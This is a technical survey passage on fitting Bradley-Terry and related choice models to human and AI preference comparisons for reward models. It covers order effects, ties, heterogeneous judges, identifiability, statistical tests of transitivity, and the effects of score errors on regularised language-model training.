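*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) cites two classic extensions of the Bradley-Terry model, one for ties by Davidson (1970) and one for the order within a pair by Davidson and Beaver (1977). Home advantage is the equivalent of an order effect in sport, and *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) includes both home advantage and ties.

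A simple way to model an order effect is to multiply the strength of the response that comes first by a factor γ:

p(y beats z when y comes first) = γh(y) / (γh(y) + h(z)).

If γ is 1.5 and two responses have equal strengths, whichever comes first wins with probability 0.6. Their probabilities of winning when placed first therefore add up to 1.2 rather than 1. The conditional preference distribution averages over both orders, so its two probabilities always add up to 1, but they depend on how often each order occurs.

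Showing each pair equally often in both orders removes most of the violation. For poems A, B and C, with strengths 1, 2 and 4, and γ = 1.5, C beats A with an average probability of 0.792. Given the other two pairs, the Bradley-Terry model would require 0.791. The two values are still close when γ = 8, at 0.652 and 0.638. But such a strong order effect makes preferences look weaker than they are, since C beats A with probability 0.80 when there is no order effect.

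A fixed order can cause a larger violation. Suppose three responses have equal strengths and γ is 1.5, but A always comes before B and C, and B before C. The earlier response in each pair then wins with probability 0.6, but the Bradley-Terry model would require A to beat C with probability 0.692.

A triplet cannot record a tie. In Davidson's model, the probability of a tie is proportional to ν√(h(y)h(z)), and the probabilities that y and z win are proportional to h(y) and h(z). If the developer discards ties, the odds of y over z are exactly h(y)/h(z), so the Bradley-Terry model fits the remaining records. If judges must choose and pick at random when they see no difference, the Bradley-Terry model fits only approximately. For the same poems with ν = 1, C then beats A with probability 0.714 instead of 0.80, while the Bradley-Terry model would require 0.715.

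In Rao and Kupper's 1967 model, a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference between two responses is below a threshold. *TODO* (2024) uses this model as the basis for a training method that allows ties. Under Rao and Kupper's model, the records left after discarding ties no longer fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If a response needs odds of at least 2 to 1 in its favour to win half the time, the odds of C over A in those records are 6 to 1, but the Bradley-Terry model would require 6.25 to 1.

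These violations are small, but forced choices also make a preference probability harder to interpret. If A beats B with probability 0.7, perhaps 70% of judges prefer A and 30% prefer B, or perhaps 40% prefer A and the other 60% see no difference and choose at random. Any share of undecided judges from 0 to 60% is compatible with that probability if they choose each response equally often. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines how far one can separate lasting differences between judges from ties that a forced choice hides.

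Keeping only the majority verdict also hides disagreement among annotators. If five independent annotators each prefer a response with probability 0.7, the majority prefers it with probability 0.84. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes a simulation study in which researchers at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology found that capturing the range of opinion generally takes more than ten raters per item.

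### Pooling judges with different scores

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, hidden context includes the judge's identity, the criterion the judge was applying, the date if preferences change over time, and momentary errors. Pooling groups of judges who have different scores generally violates the cycle condition, even if each group follows the Bradley-Terry model. But some hidden context doesn't violate it. Independent Gumbel errors, for example, produce the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

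Suppose half the judges care only about accuracy and the other half only about tone. The first group likes B and C equally and scores A four points above both. The second group likes A and B equally and scores both four points above C.

| Judges | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.982 |
| Second group | 0.500 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Both groups pooled | 0.741 | 0.741 | 0.982 |
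| Bradley-Terry, given the first two pooled values | 0.741 | 0.741 | 0.891 |

The pooled preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, and everyone agrees that A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C. But the odds of A over C are about 55 to 1, while the Bradley-Terry model requires about 8 to 1. The average gap between A and C is 4 points in both groups, yet the fitted gap is only 2.6 when all pairs are compared equally often.

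The error can also go the other way. If 80% of judges score A two points above B and B two points above C, and the other 20% have the opposite scores, A beats C with probability 0.789. A Bradley-Terry model that matched the probabilities for A against B and B against C would give 0.878.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot, in general, represent a mixture of several Bradley-Terry models, though it can in some cases, such as when a prompt has only two responses.

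### Exact fits that hide disagreement

Suppose 60% of judges score A three points above B, and the other 40% score B ten points above A. A wins a comparison with probability

0.6 σ(3) + 0.4 σ(−10) = 0.57.

A score difference of 0.29 in favour of A fits this exactly. But B's average score is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 points higher.

More anonymous comparisons of A and B don't help. If every judge scored A 0.29 points above B, the probability would be the same, but A would have the higher average. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves that comparisons cannot always identify the order of the averages when judges always choose the response they like better. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any choice probability that is a continuous function of the score difference.

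If each response's deviations from its average score are independent and follow the same distribution, then under mild conditions the fit ranks responses by their averages. *Distributional Preference Learning* gives an example of how this can fail. A company trains a chatbot for college applicants on feedback from mostly high-income students, who prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The reward model learns to give lower scores to answers that mention the grant, although this information matters far more to the students who need the money.

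*Distributional Preference Learning* proves that the fit can rank responses differently from their average scores even when a majority prefers the better response in every pair, because the fit ranks responses in the Borda order. That order also gives judges a reason to misreport their preferences. A judge who likes A best can help it by voting against A's closest rival, even when the judge likes the alternative less.

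One can dispute whether the average score is the right target. Shirali and colleagues argue for it by noting that comparisons determine each group's scores only up to an additive constant. Adding a constant to one group's scores never changes the ranking by average score, but it could change which response scores highest with its least satisfied group.

Taking the average also assumes that a point means the same for every judge. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores reflects how consistently a judge prefers one response to the other. A judge with a gap of 10 would pick the lower-scored response about once in 22,000 comparisons, but doesn't necessarily care more than three times as much as a judge with a gap of 3. *Distributional Preference Learning* also warns that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

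Even with three or more responses, the Bradley-Terry model can fit exactly and still rank the responses differently from their average scores. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of judges give long summaries 4 points, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. Another third give short ones 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0, and the rest give medium ones 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 points, and medium ones average 1. But medium summaries beat each of the others with probability 0.503, and long and short ones tie. These probabilities satisfy the cycle condition, so the model fits, and it ranks medium summaries first by 0.013 points.

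If pooled preferences violate the condition, the order can also depend on sampling. Shirali and colleagues studied this with 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated scores from people's answers and calculated the Borda order when some answer options served as opponents more often than others. For 306 questions, or 20%, some change in sampling changed the order, and for 136 of those it changed the top option. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability away from an even distribution was enough to change the order. Respondents never compared pairs of options, so these results depend on the model that turned their answers into preferences.

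### Distributional preference learning

*Distributional Preference Learning* proposes reward models that return a distribution of scores for each response, so that developers can see where hidden context matters. In the mean-and-variance version, response y has a normal distribution with mean μ(y) and variance s(y)², and

p(y ≻ z) = Φ((μ(y) − μ(z)) / √(s(y)² + s(z)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The categorical version instead gives each response a probability for each of several fixed score values. Training maximises the probability of the recorded choices, as it does for an ordinary reward model.

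Both versions draw the two scores independently, although the same judge reads both responses, so they cannot represent differences between judges that affect both responses equally and cancel. For example, the mean-and-variance version could fit the preferences among Paris, Paris plus a dollar and Rome by giving Rome a very large variance. But it could not also fit a strong preference for Rome plus a dollar over Rome, because that requires Rome's variance to be small.

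The researchers first tested the method on simulated responses, each labelled with a number a from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, a response's utility was always a. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden coin flip set the utility to 2a or 0, so the average utility was still a. The average probability of winning drops from about 0.90 just below 0.8 to 0.45 at 0.8, because responses from 0.8 upwards lose to nearly every other response half the time. An ordinary reward model's scores showed the same drop. The distributional models gave the responses from 0.8 upwards a high variance, which correctly showed where the coin flip affected utility.

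They then used HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which annotators judged some pairs of chatbot responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. If a developer combines the two parts without recording which criterion applied, the criterion becomes hidden context. To measure its effect, the researchers computed r², the share of the variation in scores due to differences between the responses' mean scores. The rest is due to variance within each response's distribution.

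| Training data | r², mean and variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions had their lowest r² on the combined data, which the researchers knew contained hidden context. But r² on the same helpfulness data was 0.89 with one version and 0.63 with the other, so r² does not directly measure how much hidden context there is.

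The researchers also tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. They counted how often a model scored the harmful response higher than a safe one. The cautious variants in the table rank responses by the 1st percentile of their score distributions instead of the mean, which penalises responses that are bad under some hidden context.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
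|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Without the cautious ranking, both distributional models did worse than the single score, so learning a distribution didn't by itself reduce the preference for harmful responses. The cautious ranking helped because harmful responses to jailbreaks are often good by one criterion and very bad by the other. It would also penalise a response that most judges like and a few dislike for reasons of taste.

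### Models with types of judges

A developer can also assume that judges belong to a few types and give each type its own scores. The developer can learn little about which types exist from anonymous pairwise comparisons. If half of the judges rank A > B > C and the other half rank C > B > A, every pair has a preference probability of 1/2. The same is true if all six rankings are equally common. If judges instead pick their favourite of the three, B never wins in the first population but wins a third of the time in the second.

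*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) summarises work by Chidambaram and colleagues, who for this reason argue for richer feedback than binary comparisons. They estimate judges' types together with a policy for each type. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, state more broadly that identifying the types requires rankings of three or more responses. This claim is too strong if we assume that there are only a few types and that each follows the Bradley-Terry model.

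Fang and colleagues report that such mixtures are not always identifiable. But with two types, at least five responses and comparisons of every pair, the probabilities determine the scores for almost all parameter values. With n responses, each type has n − 1 free scores, and the share of the first type brings the total to 2n − 1 parameters. Four responses give 6 probabilities for 7 parameters, while five give 10 probabilities for 9. A dataset with one pair per prompt gives one probability for three parameters on each prompt, so any information about the types has to come from patterns across prompts.

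Even when the parameters are identifiable, estimating them can be difficult. Chawla and colleagues simulated data from mixtures with known scores and recovered the scores in most settings. Their method failed when there were many types with similar scores or when most of the choices were noise.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a related method, MixDPO, which learns how sensitivity to preferences varies across a population. If judges share the same scores and differ only in a positive factor that multiplies every score difference, pooling them gives an additive model with a different curve, so the ranking is preserved but the Bradley-Terry model no longer fits exactly. The paper cautions that the amount of noise in a fitted model does not necessarily measure annotators' errors, because disagreement can also come from an unclear task or legitimate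 differences in preference.

Knowing which labels come from the same judge provides information that anonymous data lack. In the earlier example, 60% of judges favour A by 3 points and 40% favour B by 10. If each judge compares A and B twice, and the two verdicts are independent given the judge's scores, 54% of judges choose A both times. If every judge favours A by 0.29 points, only 33% do. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person to estimate how much the score difference varies between judges, and then adjust the training loss. The adjustment is approximate and can be inaccurate when disagreements are large. In the 60/40 population, their formula gives a variance of 27 instead of the true 41.

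If every type judges each pair, there is an exact way to recover the types' average scores. Suppose the types are equally common and each follows the Bradley-Terry model. The odds that all of them choose y rather than all choosing z are then the product of their individual odds, so the log-odds of a unanimous verdict are the sum of the types' score differences, or the number of types times the average difference. Unanimous verdicts therefore satisfy the cycle condition exactly, and fitting the model to them recovers the average scores, even if the pooled preferences violate the condition.

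The drawback is having to discard every pair on which the types disagree. If one judge favours A by 3 points and another favours B by 10, they agree only about 5% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no loss that trains the language model directly can use the discarded verdicts and still guarantee reaching the right policy as the data grow. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which requires knowing each judge's type.

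The researchers tested the unanimous-verdict method on HH-RLHF prompts with three types of simulated judge, which preferred long, short and medium-length texts respectively. An ordinary reward model trained on labels from randomly chosen types agreed with the average score in 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous verdicts agreed in 93.9%. For direct preference optimization, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. The researchers resampled the judges for every pair until they agreed, so the comparison doesn't account for the labels that would be discarded when judges disagree.

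## The data needed to recover the scores and to test the condition

Estimating the scores and testing the cycle condition require different data. A tree of comparisons can be enough to estimate every score, but it contains no cycles to test. A dataset can therefore be used to train a good reward model and still be useless for checking whether the Bradley-Terry model holds.

### When finite estimates exist

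Fang and colleagues note that one can rank all the items only if the comparison graph is connected. Finite scores require more than a connected graph. Suppose readers compare poems A and B ten times and split evenly, and poem C wins all ten of its comparisons with each of them. Raising C's score always lowers the loss, so no finite score for C minimises it. The loss for each of C's wins is 0.007 when C leads by 5 points and 0.00005 when it leads by 10.

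In 1957, L. R. Ford gave the exact condition for the data to determine finite gaps between scores. For every split of the responses into two groups, some response in each group must have beaten a response in the other. If no response in one group lost to the other group, adding a positive constant to all of that group's scores never raises the loss, so the data cannot determine a finite gap between the groups. If Ford's condition holds, the gaps stay finite because the loss on the lower group's recorded wins grows without limit as a gap widens.

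Three records are enough to meet the condition if A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. If the compared pairs form a tree, every pair needs at least one win in each direction, and a pair can easily lack one of these wins by chance. When a response wins with probability 0.9, five independent judges all choose it with probability 0.59, and 20 judges all choose it with probability 0.12.

Preference datasets for reward models typically compare each response only once, so they fail Ford's condition on every prompt, and fitting a separate score for each response would have no finite solution. For a reward model with shared parameters, a similar condition applies to the features. Suppose training adjusts only the last linear layer, which takes 4,096 numbers per response as input. If some set of weights scores the chosen response above the rejected one in every record, scaling those weights up always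 lowers the loss. With 1,000 records, such weights almost always exist because there are more weights than records. The size of the final score differences then depends on how long the developer trains the model and how strongly regularisation penalises large weights.

### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues identify two quantities that govern how well a reward model learns the order of responses from a limited number of records. One is the margin, the difference between the true scores of two responses. (This is unrelated to the margin in Llama 2's loss.) If the error in the estimated difference is smaller than the margin, the model orders the two responses correctly.

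The other quantity is the connectivity degree. Take any two score functions f and g that the reward model could represent, and let Δf and Δg be the score differences that they give a pair. The connectivity degree is

λ = min over f, g of E[(Δf − Δg)²] / Var(f − g).

The numerator averages over the pairs in the training data. The denominator is the variance of f − g across test responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. If λ is close to zero, two score functions can nearly agree on every compared pair and still disagree widely on the test responses, so the training data hardly helps to choose between them.

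With one prompt, m responses that each have their own score, and a uniform test distribution, λ equals m times the second-smallest eigenvalue of the comparison graph's Laplacian matrix. Each off-diagonal entry of this matrix is minus that pair's share of the comparisons, and the diagonal entries make each row sum to zero. λ is zero if the graph is disconnected. For ten responses and evenly spread comparisons, λ is 2.22 if judges compare all 45 pairs, 1.11 if they compare one reference response with each of the other nine, and 0.11 if the nine compared pairs form a chain.

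Errors add up along a chain. With 100 labels on each pair and nearly even preferences, each estimated log-odds has a standard error of 0.2. Over a chain of nine pairs, the estimated difference in score between the first and last responses has a standard error of 0.6. If the same 900 labels are used to compare nine responses with a single reference response, no difference has a standard error above 0.28.

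The accuracy bound combines the two quantities. Accuracy here means the share of test pairs that the reward model orders as the true scores do. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training records,

accuracy ≥ max over k > 0 of [Pr(|margin| ≥ k) − D · C / (k² λ)].

D is a constant. C increases with the complexity of the reward model and the required confidence 1 − δ, and decreases with the number of records. Accuracy is at least the share of test pairs whose margin is k or more, minus an upper bound on the share of pairs whose estimated difference is off by k or more. This lower bound on accuracy holds for every k, so one can choose the k that makes it highest. Low connectivity lowers the bound on accuracy, as does a more complex model or fewer records.

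The bound gives only a direction, not a usable number, because D is unspecified and C contains a factor that grows quickly with the largest score the model may assign. If scores range from −5 to 5, this factor is about 22,000. The factor arises because the loss is almost flat when preferences are nearly certain. When two responses' scores differ greatly, the responses are easy to order, but the size of the difference is hard to estimate. For example, with 100 labels, the standard error of the log-odds is 0.2 when the true probability is 0.5 and 1.0 when it is 0.99.

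The bound also assumes that true scores exist. Pukdee and colleagues prove a more general version for reward models that cannot represent the true scores, but it still assumes that the judges' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

They tested both quantities on the same 16-item synthetic data they used for balanced cycles. Spacing the true scores evenly, while keeping their order, widened the narrowest margins and raised accuracy most when there were few triplets. They then changed how often each response appeared. Connectivity was 3.97 when sampling was close to uniform. It fell to 0.03 when sampling strongly favoured the lowest-scoring responses and to 0.006 when it strongly favoured the highest-scoring ones, because most records were then comparisons of the same few responses. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.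 Choosing the sampling to maximise connectivity helped only when the margins were large.

A reward model can connect responses through similarity as well as through comparisons. *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes a network of responses whose edges are either comparisons or similarities that the language model learned before it saw any preferences. Uncertainty about the difference between two responses' scores accumulates along the path between them, so two responses can be close together even if nobody compared them. The analysis makes the strong assumption that a trained reward model is roughly equivalent to an ideal reasoner on that network.

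Qiu and colleagues recommend generating responses as a tree, in which many responses share their opening text and then branch. In their theory, this reduces uncertainty by a factor of up to order log n / log log n for n records. The design also helps test the condition, because judges compare pairs from a limited pool, so the same response recurs and the comparisons can form loops.

### Four training sets and one test set

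Pukdee and colleagues also measured margin and connectivity on real preference data. For each of four datasets, they trained a linear layer on a frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model, using 10,000 pairs. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, SHP comes from votes on Reddit answers, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. They evaluated all four reward models on the same UltraFeedback test pairs, which another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, had relabelled. The table gives the margins of the learned scores because the true scores are unknown.

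| Training set | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had a smaller margin than the two safety datasets but led to higher accuracy, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to its higher connectivity. UltraFeedback had the largest margin and led to the highest accuracy, although its connectivity was lower than SHP's.

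Four training sets are too few to separate the effects of margin and connectivity. UltraFeedback also comes from the same source as the test pairs, which would favour it whatever its margin. Of the two safety datasets, HH-RLHF has the larger margin and almost four times the connectivity, but its accuracy is slightly lower, a difference that chance could explain.

The connectivity values are hard to interpret. For this experiment, Pukdee and colleagues use a version of λ that equals 1 when the training and test comparisons follow the same distribution. UltraFeedback's value is 0.0009. They don't explain the gap, but part of it may come from estimating the smallest eigenvalue of a very large matrix from a limited sample. The values are safer for comparing datasets than as absolute measures.

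The experiment cannot show whether the Bradley-Terry model fits human preferences. Skywork-Reward-V2 gives each response a single score, so the test labels are transitive by construction. A reward model that misrepresented cyclic human preferences would lose no accuracy on these labels.

### Testing a single loop

The most direct test is to estimate the log-odds for each pair in a loop and check whether they sum to zero. If N independent judges compare a pair and the true probability is p, the estimated log-odds has a variance of about 1 / (N p(1 − p)). The variance of the sum is the total of these variances around the loop. Dividing the sum by its standard error gives a statistic that exceeds 1.96 in absolute value about 5% of the time when the condition holds.

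Suppose judges prefer A to B with probability 0.70, B to C with 0.66 and A to C with 0.733, where the Bradley-Terry model would require 0.82. The log-odds sum to 0.5. Near a probability of 0.7, each pair adds about 4.8/N to the variance, so the sum has a variance of about 14.3/N. To detect it with 80% power at the 5% level, the sum must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, and hence

N = 2.80² × 14.3 / 0.5² ≈ 450 labels per pair.

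That makes 1,350 labels for one loop on one prompt. The next table gives the same calculation for this loop and three from earlier sections. The approximation is rough for the smallest numbers.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Sum of log-odds | Labels per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 2.08 | 25 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | −1.39 | 80 |
| 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.733 | 0.50 | 450 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.954 | −0.26 | 4,100 |

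The last row follows Thurstone's model exactly, so telling it apart from the Bradley-Terry model on one loop would take over 12,000 labels. Longer loops also need more labels. With probabilities near 0.7, detecting a sum of 0.5 around a loop of six responses takes about 900 labels on each of the six pairs.

A goodness-of-fit test checks all the loops of a prompt together. It compares the fitted Bradley-Terry model with an unrestricted model, which simply gives each pair its observed share of wins. The statistic is

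G² = 2 Σ N · [p̂ log(p̂/q̂) + (1 − p̂) log((1 − p̂)/(1 − q̂))],

where p̂ is the observed share, q̂ is the fitted probability and the sum runs over the compared pairs. The bracket is the divergence that the Bradley-Terry fit minimises. If the model holds and every pair has many labels, G² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each independent constraint, e − m + c in all. Suppose 100 judges compare each pair in the second row of the table and their choices match the probabilities exactly. The fitted probabilities are 0.68, 0.68 and 0.82, and G² is 10.8. The 5% limit for one degree of freedom is 3.84, so the test rejects the model.

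One can also train a more flexible model, such as a network that takes both responses as input at once, and compare its log loss on held-out labels with that of the Bradley-Terry model. The comparison should use log loss because accuracy measures only whether a model ranks the two responses correctly. A lower loss for the flexible model suggests that the Bradley-Terry model fits poorly only if the two models have similar features and capacity. A higher loss doesn't show that the Bradley-Terry model holds, since Elo often predicted best on data for which Tang and colleagues had rejected Bradley-Terry.

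Pukdee and colleagues instead suggest standard tests of whether the chosen and rejected responses are independent given the prompt. Such a test can reject independence solely because of which responses were paired and how often, so loops are more direct evidence.

### Pooling many prompts

Few developers can collect 450 labels on every pair, so a practical test has to combine data from many prompts. It can do this by adding up the squares of the loop sums, each divided by its variance. Averaging the loop sums themselves would let a positive sum on one prompt cancel a negative sum on another. If every prompt has a loop sum of 0.5 or −0.5 and probabilities near 0.7, the pooled test needs about 125 prompts with 20 labels per pair, or 7,500 labels. With 10 labels per pair, it needs about 450 prompts and 13,500 labels. If only a tenth of the prompts violate the condition, it needs about 90 times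 as many prompts.

With only 10 labels on a pair, judges sometimes all agree, which makes the estimated log-odds infinite. Summing G² over prompts avoids infinite values, but with so few labels G² doesn't follow the chi-squared distribution closely. The developer can instead simulate many datasets from the fitted Bradley-Terry model, with the same number of labels on each pair, and reject the model if the real total exceeds 95% of the simulated totals.

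One label per pair is nearly useless for testing the condition. Under the Bradley-Terry model, up to 25% of triples can be cyclic by chance, so only a higher rate is evidence against the model. Every language-model judge in the earlier table had a cycle rate below 25%, so those rates alone do not rule out the model.

Two labels per pair are enough for a valid test. The test divides the labels for each prompt into two sets, each with one verdict on each of the three pairs. A set gets +1 if A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, −1 if all three verdicts went the other way, and 0 otherwise. On average, this number equals the difference between the two sides of the product rule. The product of the two sets' numbers therefore averages to the square of that difference. The square is zero under the Bradley-Terry model and never negative, so violations on different prompts cannot cancel. The test needs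 about 150 prompts if every prompt has a cycle with probabilities of 2/3, but about 44,000 if the violations are the size of the one that 450 labels per pair would detect.

### Limits on any test

*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) derives the critical threshold, the smallest violation that any test can detect, for n items and k labels per pair, under some conditions on the preferences. The paper measures a violation by the typical difference between the true probabilities and those of the closest Bradley-Terry model. A violation counts as detectable if some test's worst-case false alarm and miss rates add up to at most 1/2. If judges compare all pairs, the threshold is proportional to 1/√(nk), so quadrupling the number of items halves it, even if the number of labels per pair stays the same.

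One test uses the random walk behind Kolmogorov's criterion. It estimates the share of time the walk spends at each item and checks whether these shares reproduce the observed preferences.

Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, extend the analysis to additive models with a known curve, including Thurstone's. They fit the scores to half of the labels and use the other half to estimate the squared distance between the true and fitted probabilities. If y wins each comparison with probability p and wins Z of k comparisons, (Z/k)² overestimates p² on average because of chance variation, but Z(Z − 1) / (k(k − 1)) equals p² on average. This correction needs at least two labels per pair in the second half.

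The 2025 test also works when the comparison graph is disconnected and the scores are not fully determined, so one can apply it to many prompts at once. But its guarantee is weak when there are many prompts with few responses each. By Makur and Singh's formula, the test is then guaranteed to detect a violation only if its typical size on a compared pair is at least of order 1/√k. Adding prompts doesn't lower this threshold, because every new prompt adds new scores to estimate. The two-label method above avoids this limit because it doesn't estimate scores. For sparse graphs, there is a gap between what Makur and Singh's test achieves and what they prove impossible, so better tests may exist.

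Their lower bound builds on work by Seshadri and Ugander (2019) on testing independence of irrelevant alternatives, the property behind Luce's axiom. Seshadri and Ugander derived limits that depend on how the comparison graph splits into loops, but they measured violations differently and did not propose a test. Testing the full axiom is a much larger task than testing pairs, because ten responses form 45 pairs but 1,013 sets of two or more, and a violation could occur in any of those sets.

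Makur and Singh applied their test to votes from Chatbot Arena, starting with the 5 language models that appeared most often and going up to 21. They split the votes at random many times and calculated the test statistic for each split. The statistic exceeded the simulated 5% limit in about 10% of the splits for small groups and about 60% for 21 models. They conclude that the Bradley-Terry model fits small groups well and suggest groups of about nine for ratings. But the test can also detect smaller violations when there are more items, so a rising rejection rate does not show that the fit gets worse.

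The analysis also kept the two presentation orders separate, so a preference for whichever answer came first counts as a violation. Makur and Singh show in the 2024 paper that a weighted version of the squared distance splits exactly into a part due to presentation order and a part due to inconsistency around cycles. Reporting each part would show whether the Chatbot Arena result comes from presentation order or from cycles.

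### A procedure for testing the condition

A developer whose dataset has one pair per prompt cannot use it to test the condition, but can collect a smaller set of comparisons for that test.

1. Sample several hundred prompts from the intended use, and generate at least three responses to each with the models that supply the training data.
2. Have judges compare all three pairs for each prompt. With more responses, choose pairs that close short loops. Fix the schedule in advance, because the tests assume that it does not depend on the verdicts.
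3. Collect 10 to 20 independent labels per pair, half in each presentation order, and record the order. If the judge is a language model that reports probabilities for its verdicts, use those instead of repeated samples.
4. Record who gave each label, and assign the same mix of judges to every pair. Otherwise a difference between groups of judges can look like a cycle.
5. Measure the order effect first. Then average over the two orders, add up G² over all prompts and compare the total with simulated data. If the same judges compare several pairs of a prompt, their verdicts are not independent, and the simulation has to reproduce this.
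6. Predict each pair's log-odds from the other two pairs of the loop, and compare the prediction with the judges' choices. Judge the model by the size of these errors, not by the rejection alone.

Makur and Singh also derive limits on their 2025 test's error that hold at every stage of data collection. With suitable thresholds, a developer can check the result after each round of labels and stop early without raising the risk of a false alarm.

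If the pooled labels fail the test, the developer can look for the cause by using the recorded identities to test each judge's labels separately. This test combines prompts and needs at least two labels per pair from separate sittings. If the individual judges pass, they probably disagree with each other, and separate scores for groups of judges may fit. If the individual judges also fail, separating them won't help, and the developer needs a model in which a response's score can depend on what it is compared with.

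## Effects on language models trained from the scores

Developers mainly use a reward model's scores to pick the highest-scoring of several sampled responses, or to train the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. If the scores are in the right order but the differences between them are wrong, developers still pick the same response, but the errors generally change how often the trained model gives each response.

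### The regularised optimum

Developers rarely train a language model to maximise the score alone. They also penalise it for moving away from a reference model, usually the model from which training starts. For each prompt x, they maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives response y, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the trained model's responses, and the positive number β sets the size of the penalty. The distribution that maximises this objective is

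π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it reaches its maximum of zero when π = π*.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the same result for two responses:

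log [π*(y)/π*(y′)] = log [π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] + (r(y) − r(y′))/β.

The trained model depends on the differences between a prompt's scores, so the arbitrary constant that can be added to all of them has no effect. If the reference model produces two responses equally often and β = 1, a score difference of 1 makes the trained model produce the higher-scoring one 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 raises this to 88%. With β = 0.1, a difference of 1 gives odds of about 22,000 to 1.

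Errors in the scores carry over to the trained model in the same way. In the earlier example, where judges prefer A to B and B to C with probability 0.6, and A to C with probability 0.9, the fitted score difference between A and C ranged from 1.09 to 1.72, depending on how often judges compared each pair. With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the trained model would give A between 3.0 and 5.6 times as often as C, whereas the judges prefer A to C with odds of 9 to 1.

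A small β can turn a small error in the scores into a large error in the trained model. In the earlier cycle with probabilities of 0.7, extra comparisons of A with B gave A, C and B scores of 0.16, 0 and −0.16. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the trained model produces A about 81% of the time, C 16% and B 3%. Yet the three responses are symmetric in the judges' preferences, and judges choose C over A 70% of the time.

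### When only the order matters

Picking the best of several samples uses only the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the choice unchanged. Suppose a model gives answers A and B with probability 1/2 each, and A has the higher score. The best of four samples is A with probability 1 − 1/16, or 94%, whether the difference in score is 0.01 or 10. Mistakes in the order can still change the choice, including those that come from hidden context or from the difference between the Borda order and majority preferences.

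The regularised optimum doesn't have this property. Doubling all scores has the same effect as halving β, so a developer can correct for a uniform change in scale by tuning β. But if the fit shrinks large score differences more than small ones, no single β corrects both.

Score differences can even determine which response the trained model gives most often. If the reference model gives a worse response 100 times as often as a better one, the trained model gives the better one more often only if its score is higher by more than β log 100. This is about 4.6 points when β = 1 and 0.46 when β = 0.1.

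### Order-consistent classifiers

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to preserve the order of responses. They assume that annotators are more likely to choose the better response when the difference in true utility is larger, but do not specify the curve relating that difference to the probability of choosing correctly. Bradley-Terry and Thurstone are special cases of this assumption.

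One alternative to the Bradley-Terry loss is an ordinary classifier. The developer marks every chosen response as positive and every rejected one as negative, ignores the pairing, and trains the classifier to predict the mark from a single prompt and response. The classifier's log-odds serve as the score. The developer can then use standard methods such as decision trees, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss needs a model that processes both responses and subtracts their scores.

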